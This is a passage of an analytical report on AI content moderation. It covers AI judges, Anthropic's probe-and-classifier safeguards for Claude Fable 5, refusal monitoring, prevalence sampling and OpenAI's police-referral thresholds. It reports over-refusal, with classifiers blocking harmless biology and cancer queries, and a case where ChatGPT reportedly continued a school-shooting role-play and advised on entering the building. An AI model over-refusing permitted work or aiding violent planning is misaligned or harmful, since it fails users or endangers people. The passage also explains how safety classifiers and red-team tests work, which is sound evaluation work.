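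When GPT-5.6-sol judged the same case twice under the same policy, it gave different verdicts about one time in 16. For a decision as serious as a ban, a company could run the judge several times and send any case with a split result to a reviewer.

Weng and colleagues propose that anyone who relies on an AI judge publish a Judge Card. The card identifies the model version, the test date, the policy, the cases and the settings. It then gives the rate of random variation, the excess flip rate for each kind of rewrite, the effect of switching from strict to lenient, the share of flips on clear cases and the number of unreadable replies. A summary score combines three of these, with a minimum of zero:

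score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of flips on clear cases after equivalent rewrites)

GPT-5.4-mini scored highest, at 0.70, and Gemini scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how the researchers counted unreadable replies. GPT-5.6-sol scored only 0.54, even though it was the judge least sensitive to rewording. Its entire deduction came from the last term, which isn't corrected for random variation. The separate figures on the card are more useful than the score.

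A card also applies only to the policy used in the test. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess flip rate of the four small judges (1.1%) to the highest (6.1%). A company can't assume that a judge will do well under its own policy because it did well under someone else's, or that an old result still holds after the supplier updates the model.

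The judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases, which suggests using a majority vote as another safeguard. If three judges each wrongly change their verdicts on 5% of clear cases, independently of one another, the majority verdict will wrongly change on less than 1%. A majority vote doesn't help if the policy is unclear and all three judges misread it in the same way.

### Labels, reasons and detailed rules

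In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested how much detail an AI judge needs in a policy. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, in four groups of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the harmful ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts and 34.6% of the posts resembling harmful ones to be unsafe.

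The shortest version of the policy was 242 words long and gave only a one-sentence definition of each label. Other versions added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules, or both. For example, the short definition of "rude" covers crude language without a constructive purpose. The detailed rules allow crude language that expresses exasperation with a situation and doesn't attack anyone. A judge with only the definition might flag someone for swearing at a broken printer, which the detailed rules allow.

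On the random posts, detailed rules roughly halved the judges' flag rates and raised their F1 scores by up to 25%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own system had an F1 of 0.22, because it flagged no safe posts in this group but caught only about one unsafe post in eight. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so a company that considers a miss far worse than a false alarm should look at them separately. Small differences in these scores mean little, because only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe and each one changed recall by about four percentage points.

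Short labels left the judges to decide what words like "rude" cover, and the judges interpreted these words more broadly than the researchers did. Adding exceptions corrected this and in effect raised the cut-off. More detail won't always reduce flags, though, because a rule listing further kinds of threat could increase them.

The gain may partly reflect how the researchers set up the test. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues wrote the detailed rules largely from the documentation of the image classifier that Bluesky uses. They labelled posts using explicit rules on matters such as figurative violence and political criticism, which the detailed policy also covers. The judges may have improved because the detailed policy gave them some of the exceptions the researchers had used for labelling. A company would also want to write its reviewers'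 exceptions into its policy, because an AI judge can't apply exceptions it isn't given.

Detailed rules didn't end disagreement. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen3.5 called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these disputes and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of them. The models cited rules after giving their verdicts, so those rules may not have produced the verdicts. Still, a company could use the citations to find exceptions that need clearer wording.

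Some judges hardly follow the policy they are given. Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on its own list of harms, had an F1 of 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it is based on. A judge that ignored the policy completely would pass every test that rewords the policy without changing its meaning, so a company also needs to check that its judge's decisions change when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient.

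### Why 95% stability can hide large changes

Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 gave the same verdict on 95% to 96% of the random posts under all four versions of the policy. This seems hard to reconcile with the strict-to-lenient test, in which 32% to 71% of verdicts changed.

The studies differ mainly in their cases. Most random posts are harmless under any reasonable wording. If a judge flags 80 of 1,000 posts under a short policy and only 40 of those under a detailed one, its flag rate halves, but 96% of its verdicts stay the same. By contrast, about two-thirds of the agent records in the other study were unsafe, and the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous ones. They also tried to change how strict the policy was, while Majumdar's team only added explanation and detail.

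The same judge could produce both results. Suppose 97% of a service's conversations are plainly harmless and the other 3% are borderline. If a new wording changes 1% of the verdicts on the harmless conversations and 40% of those on the borderline ones, only about 2.2% of all verdicts change. The company could truthfully report that its judge is 98% stable, but that figure would hide how often verdicts change in borderline cases. Companies should therefore report stability separately for those cases, as they should with agreement between reviewers.

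### Deciding by precedent

A company can show the judge past decisions instead of explaining a policy in detail. Majumdar and colleagues gave judges the short definitions and ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each label. With the most typical posts as examples, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the full written policy. But Gemini cost 2.7 times as much to run, and Gemma was about six and a half times slower, because every prompt contained many posts and images.

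The choice of examples strongly affected the false positive rate on random posts. Across ten models, it averaged 13.6% with typical examples and 28.7% with the past posts most similar to the new one. This is surprising, since a lawyer would look for the closest precedent. The researchers suspect that several models matched superficial words or visual features. Past decisions can also be wrong. The researchers considered about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled harmful to be safe.

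*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) separates guidance from written rules and guidance from past cases by giving models the five most similar past cases with or without the rules. In one condition, it also replaces the policy's label names with arbitrary codes, so that a model has to rely on the pattern of past decisions.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that removes the language model from the final decision. A model first extracts a post's main claim, topic and most suspicious passages. The system converts these into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that lies close to the embeddings of similar posts. It then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 past decisions. Each case has its own similarity cut-off and votes for its label only if the new post is similar enough.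 The label with the most votes wins, and if no case is similar enough to vote, the post goes to a human reviewer.

The researchers tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added exemptions to the policy, which changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. After the library's labels were updated, the system's average recall across the four levels fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, while the recall of a model trained on the original labels fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

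Lu and colleagues describe the method as training-free, but if the changed labels were spread evenly, someone had to relabel about 8,000 stored cases. The test covers only one topic on one platform. The main advantage for a company is that it can trace every verdict to particular past cases and correct those it now thinks are wrong.

But the choice of stored cases also affects the threshold. Lu and colleagues warn that a label with too many stored cases can win votes simply because it is common. A company that keeps adding harmful examples could therefore make its system stricter without changing any rule. Comparing cases by similarity can also miss the most important fact, since a ransom note written for a novel may closely resemble a real one.

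### When two verdicts are defensible

All these tests compare the judge with a correct answer, which some cases may not have. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied cases in which a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. Researchers usually make each rater choose one answer, then combine the choices into a single "correct" label. This can favour the wrong judge, because people and models may differ in how they pick one answer when several are reasonable.

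Suppose a company tests two AI judges on 100 conversations, of which 60 are clear and 40 could defensibly be judged either way. Its reviewers have to choose one verdict for each, and they give users the benefit of the doubt by marking all 40 as harmless. Judge A does the same but gets 10 clear cases wrong, so it agrees with the reviewers on 90 conversations. Judge B gets every clear case right but marks the other 40 as violations, so it agrees on only 60. The company would pick Judge A because it agrees with the reviewers more often, even though all of Judge B's verdicts were defensible.

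Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method sometimes chose a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method chose. In a simpler version, from an earlier draft titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), they add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

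The company still has to act on these cases, so its policy needs to specify what happens when both verdicts are defensible. The company might flag such a conversation for review but not ban the user. It can then test whether a judge follows that rule. If the rule gave users the benefit of the doubt, Judge B's 40 violations would count as errors. Raters may still disagree about which verdicts are defensible, as with any middle category, but the company no longer treats an arbitrary choice as the correct verdict.

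### From test sets to live traffic

A judge's precision can be much lower at a realistic base rate than on a benchmark. On the random Bluesky posts, Gemini's precision of 0.55 corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1.5%. In the first section's example, 400 of a million conversations were harmful. With the same recall and false positive rate, Gemini would flag about 270 of those 400 and about 15,000 harmless conversations, a precision of less than 2%.

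A perfect result on a small test can be misleading too. With the full written policy, none of the four leading models that Majumdar and colleagues compared flagged any of the 1,000 posts from verified organisations. But a judge with a false positive rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them, and it would flag 3,000 of every million harmless conversations. The false positive rate may also be higher for ordinary users, who swear and joke more than organisations such as universities do.

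Benchmarks also often leave out context. Majumdar and colleagues showed each post without its thread, and they note that whether a reply is rude may depend on what came before. Real policies are also longer. The agent judges worked with six rules, while Meta's moderation policy has more than 26,000 words and far more exceptions that a rewrite could change.

The posts in a benchmark are also fixed, whereas live users can reword a blocked message. The correct answers in these collections are the opinions of people who read the posts or records. They can show whether a judge agrees with careful readers about what counts as a threat, but not whether any writer carried one out, because nobody followed up.

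## Deployed classifiers: published settings and outside monitoring

A few companies have published figures on how often their classifiers flag live traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has also explained how its researchers chose their cut-offs.

### Choosing a cut-off by flag rate

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers learn from artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework under these rules, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the treaty banning chemical weapons controls most strictly.

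In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off score for refusals by running a classifier on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and adjusting the cut-off until the classifier would refuse 0.1% of them. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that puts the cut-off just below the 100th-highest score. The method doesn't require labelled conversations, and it works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because only their order matters.

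One version of the system had two stages. A small classifier that used little computing power checked every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decided whether to block them. The researchers set the second stage's cut-off by the WildChat method, but set the first stage's low enough to catch the vast majority of harmful examples from Anthropic's own tests. About 10% of traffic went to the second stage. A false alarm in the first stage only uses some extra computing time, but a harmful exchange that it misses never reaches the second stage and so isn't blocked.

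In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe averages its scores over a run of text so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. Anthropic ran a "shadow" test of the system on a month of live traffic from December 2025, recording what it would have refused. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

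Anthropic compares this rate with 0.38% for the system it described in 2025 and reports an 87% drop. That overstates the improvement, because the earlier design refused only 0.073% of live traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it with the 0.1% WildChat setting. The like-for-like drop is about a third.

| System | Refused on live traffic | Serious failures per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|
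| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The first two systems had the same 0.1% target on WildChat, but one refused nearly twice as much live traffic as the other. A target set on a public sample therefore only roughly predicts the refusal rate for a company's own users.

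### What the flag rate leaves out

Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges, and in 100 of them someone seeks help with a weapon. Two classifiers each flag 0.05% of the exchanges.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 5 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 95 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 4,905 | 4,995 |

The company would see the same flag rate and almost the same false positive rate, even though one classifier is excellent and the other is nearly useless. A flag rate of 0.05% means the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, but the miss rate could be almost anything. Anthropic's summary treats the flag rate as the false positive rate, describing the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper counts all queries.

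The flag rate also limits recall when harmful prompts outnumber flags. If 0.04% of prompts involve self-harm, as in OpenAI's sample, even a perfect classifier would miss three-quarters of them if it were set to flag only 0.01% of all prompts. Resetting the cut-off every month to keep the flag rate steady would be worse. If dangerous requests became more common, the cut-off would rise, and the system would allow messages it had blocked a month earlier. Calibrating on a fixed sample, as Anthropic's researchers did, avoids this.

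Anthropic measured misses separately by having testers try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The table's last column counts serious failures, meaning approaches that worked on more than five of the eight. The classifier that read prompts and answers together had about half the failure rate of the earlier design, even though both had the same WildChat target. That difference could be chance, since it is based on only 2 failures against 13. The final system's figure is based on only one failure in about 198,000 attempts. These tests measure how well the system resists people trying hard to beat it, not the share of real harmful requests it misses.

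An overall flag rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers they compared it with, although all had the same 0.1% target. Suppose biologists send 1% of a service's queries but receive half its refusals. If the overall flag rate is 0.05%, the service refuses 2.5% of biologists' queries, about 100 times the rate for everyone else.

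### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with much stronger biology and cybersecurity skills, and deliberately accepted many more false alarms. The company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It called these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin much wider than for any earlier model. At first, the company also blocked almost every biology query (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

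The expected-cost rule supports a very low cut-off if a miss could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic also made false alarms less harmful by sending blocked requests to a less capable Claude model, so a user with a harmless question gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

The false alarms still affected users. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards just by using standard cancer terminology. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

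At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a switch to the weaker model. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in the earlier test, because the two systems covered different subjects and the earlier figure is a share of queries. A session can contain many queries. If each session had 20 and refusals were independent, refusing 0.05% of queries would affect about 1% of sessions. A company that publishes a flag rate should therefore specify whether it is a share of messages, sessions or users.

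### Moving a cut-off or improving the detector

A company can reduce flags by raising the cut-off, building a better detector or changing the rules about what counts as harmful. These changes affect misses very differently, so a fall in flags means little on its own.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a better image classifier for detecting child sexual abuse images, including new ones that are not in any database of known material. The Indian Express (2026) reported that in early tests with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, and that its flags were twice as likely to be right. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* says the comparison is with OpenAI's existing system. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* adds that human reviewers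 confirmed 72% of the flags as new abuse material.

If all these figures apply to the same images, they imply roughly the following for every 1,000 images that the existing tool flags:

| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images among them | 374 | 374 |
| Other images | 626 | 146 |
| Precision | 37% | 72% |

On these numbers, false alarms fall by about 77%. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports a 48% fall, but that doesn't fit the other figures. If false alarms fell by 48% and 72% of the new flags were correct, the existing tool would already have been right 57% of the time, so precision would have risen by only about a quarter.

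If OpenAI had instead raised the existing tool's cut-off until it flagged only 520 images, the tool would have stopped flagging some abusive images, unless the 480 with the lowest scores were all harmless. The new classifier apparently separates abusive images from harmless ones better, so reviewers get the same result with half the work.

Finding "the same number" of abusive images shows only how the new classifier compares with the old tool. If both miss another 200, the test won't show it unless someone also checks images that neither tool flagged. The two tools may also find different images, even if they find the same number.

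Anthropic's later changes to Fable 5 are harder to interpret because they combined several methods. In August 2026, the company announced that biology questions would trigger about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. They checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use (potentially beneficial or harmful) research requests. The announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests missed before and after, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from better detection and how much from a narrower safety margin.

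Anthropic also changed its cybersecurity rules with Fable 5.1, released in September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it promises about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities. It also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but blocking such a request in August followed the rules at the time. Whether a block is a false positive depends on the version of the rules, so a company must judge the same cases under both versions to compare false positive rates across a rule change.

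Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 does report recall. The classifiers caught every request in a test set of harmful cybersecurity requests, although their wide safety margin still makes them more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The perfect result is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the examples, and the classifiers could still miss requests unlike them.

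### Checking for changes from outside

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch, and the safeguards switched the conversation to a weaker model. When the journalist wrote the article soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. Two attempts aren't enough to tell whether the company changed the system or the result varied by chance.

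Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) made this kind of check systematic in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They chose 421 social issues, mostly from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, and collected Wikipedia pages about each one. Every two weeks, their system, AI Watchman, prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek (in both English and Chinese for DeepSeek) to repeat passages from these pages and records refusals. It also runs the passages through OpenAI's moderation classifier. The researchers used Wikipedia because its neutral tone makes a refusal more likely to reflect the subject than the wording.

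Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. The researchers also found unannounced changes. GPT-4.1 refused much more content about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion in early September.

Because the passages stay the same, a lasting change in refusals that is larger than random variation must come from the system. Comparing topics also helps identify the cause, because a chatbot that had only become less willing to repeat long texts should refuse more often on most topics, not just one.

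An outsider still can't tell whether the company made the change deliberately or the system drifted, or whether the change was to the model, its hidden instructions, a separate filter or a cut-off. Dai and colleagues note that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills around the time GPT-5 began refusing, but the timing is weak evidence because, with hundreds of topics under observation, some changes will coincide with related news by chance. The researchers reasonably present such findings as a starting point for investigation.

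The researchers collected only about ten pages per topic, so one extra refusal can raise a topic's rate by about ten percentage points. AI judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts, and chatbots may too, so an auditor should send each passage several times before concluding that anything has changed. Fortnightly checks could also miss a brief change like the one with the protein question.

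The results also may not match what ordinary users experience, since few people ask a chatbot to recite encyclopedia articles. An auditor can see only refusals. If a company flags a conversation for review without telling the user, or reports it to the police, the chatbot's answer may not show it.

### Measuring harm separately from enforcement

A company can look inside its own system, but its flag rate still mixes changes in users' behaviour with changes in the classifier. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest separates the two. Every day, it estimates the prevalence of violations, which is a base rate weighted by how often people see each item:

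prevalence = views of violating content / all views

Violations are rare, so a purely random sample would contain very few. Pinterest therefore samples items more often if many people have seen them or if its safety models give them a high risk score. It then corrects for this by giving those items less weight, so an item ten times as likely as another to be sampled counts a tenth as much in the totals. The risk score affects only the chance of selection, and a language model with a written policy labels each sampled item as a violation or not. Pinterest can therefore change the score at which it removes content and still compare this month's prevalence with last month's.

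Because the sample includes conversations below the cut-off, this method could also help a chatbot company estimate how many harmful conversations its classifier misses, which a flag rate doesn't show. If the company estimated that 1,000 conversations a day contained harassment and its classifier caught 600 of them, recall would be 60%. The method is much less useful for planned attacks. If one conversation in a million were dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 would usually contain none, and sampling more high-scoring conversations wouldn't help much to find dangerous ones that the classifier scores low. The company would also have to examine many harmless private conversations, which some users will object to even if only a model reads them.

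The labelling model makes mistakes too, and they distort the estimate in the same way that a classifier's mistakes distort a flag rate. Suppose 0.1% of views are of violating content, and the labelling model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. If an update doubles the false positive rate to 0.2%, the measured figure rises to 0.29%. The company would think violations had risen by half when only the labelling model had changed. If it knows the model's current error rates, it can correct the estimate:

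true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Pinterest uses this correction only when the false positive rate is large relative to the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels could be mistaken for a real trend. When prevalence changes by more than a set amount in a week, staff rerun the labelling model on the same items and send the items that most affect the estimate to experts. If the model caused the change, staff correct the figures for the affected days.

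### Testing every update

Before Pinterest starts measuring violations of a policy, the labelling model and its prompt must do well enough on an expert-labelled reference set. The company also compares the model's prevalence estimates with estimates based on the majority label from three people. It keeps checking the model against human judgment after launch, because a new model, a new policy or new kinds of content can change how well the labelling works.

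A chatbot company should require a similar test before launch and before every update. It should number each version of its policy, use a fixed version of the model rather than whatever the supplier currently offers, and record both versions with every verdict. Staff can then run the old and new systems on the same reference set. If only the model has changed and the verdicts differ, the company can accept the differences, adjust the prompt or keep the old model.

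The comparison has to be case by case. If an update flags 50 previously allowed cases and clears 50 previously flagged ones, the flag rate doesn't change, even though 100 users would get a different result. If the company changes a rule on purpose, experts also have to relabel the cases it affects. Otherwise, a cybersecurity classifier that correctly followed Anthropic's September rules would fail a test based on the August rules.

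The reference set also has to be large enough to detect the errors that matter. If an update doubles the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a company testing 1,000 harmless cases would expect one false alarm before the update and two afterwards, a difference it couldn't distinguish from chance. With 10,000 cases, it would expect 10 and 20, and would usually notice. The company can detect a change in how the system applies the policy with a few hundred borderline cases, but it needs thousands of ordinary ones to find out whether an update will interrupt more harmless users.

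## A case history: when OpenAI reports users to the police

Outsiders can test when a chatbot refuses a question, but they can't tell from its answers whether the company has referred a user to the police. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's referrals has emerged since a shooting in Canada in February 2026, through lawsuits, leaks to journalists and the company's statements.

### A ban in June and an attack in February

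In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some saw warning signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account, but the managers decided not to contact the police.

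On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. A spokeswoman said that in June the account had not met the threshold for a referral, which was "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

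The police already knew things that OpenAI probably didn't. Officers had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns, and the authorities had once temporarily removed firearms from it, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. Suppose the conversations alone suggested a 2% chance of violence, and a police history like this one is ten times as common among people who go on to attack someone as among those who don't. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined chance is about 17%. A referral can therefore be worthwhile even when the company's own evidence is weak, as long as the police check their records before they send officers.

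Judging whether OpenAI applied its threshold correctly in June requires knowing what the user wrote, but the company fought to keep the full conversations sealed. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had also refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December 2026, a US judge ordered their release, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. Readers will be able to see the material the reviewers had, but to judge whether the reviewers were consistent, they would also need to see similar accounts that OpenAI banned or referred to the police at the time.

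### An old phrase with looser criteria

Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She said that OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and police experts to refine its criteria. It had made them "more flexible" because a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

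In its post of 28 April, OpenAI repeated that users need not mention these three things, but kept the phrase "imminent and credible risk". People speaking for the company have described the threshold in several ways:

| Date of statement | Source | What a referral requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI, as summarised by Gizmodo | An "imminent threat to others" |
| February 2026 | Spokeswoman, about June 2025 | "A credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" |
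| 26 February 2026 | O’Leary, about June 2025 | "Credible and imminent planning" |
| 26 February 2026 | O’Leary, about the refined criteria | "An imminent and credible risk" |
| 28 April 2026 | OpenAI | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |

These may be loose paraphrases of one internal rule, but they would lead to different decisions. Someone who talks about guns every night and admires school shooters may be a risk without having planned anything. The April wording also leaves out "serious physical", so a reviewer who took it literally could refer a user who was about to slap somebody.

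Dropping the requirement for a target, means and timing should raise recall, because some dangerous people never mention all three. But it also made the threshold less measurable. The April post mentions "structured criteria" for assessing risk but doesn't list them, so investigators may have more exact guidance than the public does.

It is also unclear what "imminent" now means. The attack came about eight months after the ban, though nobody could have known that in June, and the user might have acted much sooner. If OpenAI would refer the same conversations today, "imminent" must cover a danger with no known date. Someone who takes the word in its ordinary sense, as within hours or days, would expect a much stricter threshold.

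O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so it began before the shooting. She didn't say when the looser criteria took effect. If they were in force by, say, December 2025, OpenAI could have used them to reconsider accounts it had recently banned for violence, and might have referred this account to the police two months before the attack. O'Leary didn't mention such a review. A company that loosens a threshold should apply the new version to recent cases that fell just short of the old one, especially those its staff argued over.

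OpenAI's enforcement of the ban was also weak. The user opened a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after the police had released her name. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return and would regularly reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to flag violence. Solomon replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out these commitments (BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*).

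### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

Before these changes, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to the Indian newspaper Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of the year. At that pace, it would make at least 800 a year:

800 / 30 ≈ 27 and 800 / 15 ≈ 53

Referrals have therefore risen roughly 27 to 53 times. It would be a mistake to conclude that the threshold is 27 to 53 times looser, because a referral is the last of several steps:

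referrals = conversations × share that reach an investigator × share of those that the investigator refers

If each of the three had tripled, referrals would have risen 27-fold. Only the last one depends on the referral threshold, and that share can rise without a change in the threshold if the cases reaching investigators become more serious.

Several other changes could have contributed:

- More people may use ChatGPT, or a larger share of them may discuss violence.
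- Detection may have improved. In April, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had become better at recognising warning signs across long conversations, and its monitoring systems may have improved too.
- OpenAI may have lowered the cut-offs in its automated systems or hired more investigators.
- The two figures may count different things. The first came from unnamed people and may leave out some kinds of referral, while the second could include several reports about one user.
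- The third quarter may have been unusual, for example because of copycat threats.
- Reviewers may have become more cautious after the shooting, beyond what the new criteria required.

Growth in the use of ChatGPT probably explains only part of the rise in referrals. Government requests for users' data don't depend on OpenAI's referral threshold, so they give a rough idea of how quickly its contact with the police has grown for other reasons. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 309 requests in the second half of 2025 (224 for information other than the content of conversations, 75 for content and 10 emergency requests). Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 in the first half of 2026 (620, 146 and 28 respectively), about 2.6 times as many. If referrals had grown at the same rate for a full year, they would have gone from 15–30 to about 100–200 a year, still far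 below 800. The comparison is crude, because police may request data more often simply as they learn that it exists.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI also didn't give the number of users or conversations that the referrals came from. Without these numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate the share of users it reports or the precision of its referrals.

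OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as evidence. One concerned a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his client's guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

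That case shows why both sides feel strongly. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. If the man was inventing a story with the chatbot's encouragement, he lost nearly two months of freedom, and the missing replies might have helped him prove that it was fiction. The other story was about cyberstalking in Florida, which suggests that OpenAI's referrals may cover more than planned killings. Two examples, one of them disputed, reveal little about the other 200.

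### A meeting about ten cases

In summer 2025, OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to work out criteria for reporting users to the police, using about ten real cases. Mint reports that the investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing what chief executive Sam Altman had said internally. OpenAI has also said that unannounced police visits may distress young people and their families.

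The staff reviewed the case of a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. OpenAI had reported that student, but not a teenager in Texas who had ChatGPT role-play scenes in which he shot his teachers and classmates. The Texas teenager uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of the school, and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing along with their boyfriends. ChatGPT reportedly continued the role-play for hours and advised him on where to enter the building.

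The Texas conversations contained a target and a means, but no clear statement that the user meant to act. A checklist of target, means and timing would not have settled the case, because someone can supply all three inside a fantasy. The reviewers had to decide whether the role-play was preparation, and people reading the same transcript could reasonably disagree.

The employees who spoke to the newspaper knew of no violence by the Texas teenager since then. This only weakly supports the decision not to report him, since most people who alarm a reviewer never attack anyone. Similarly, the Tumbler Ridge attack doesn't prove that the June decision was unreasonable when OpenAI made it. A fair test would take all the accounts that staff considered referring in 2025, count how many of the owners later hurt someone, and estimate how many of those attacks a referral could have prevented. OpenAI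 has the list of accounts but would need police help to learn what happened afterwards.

Decisions on hard cases like these clarify an open standard only if later reviewers follow them. When people from four departments take part in a decision, it also matters who has the final say. Families of the victims allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled advice to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

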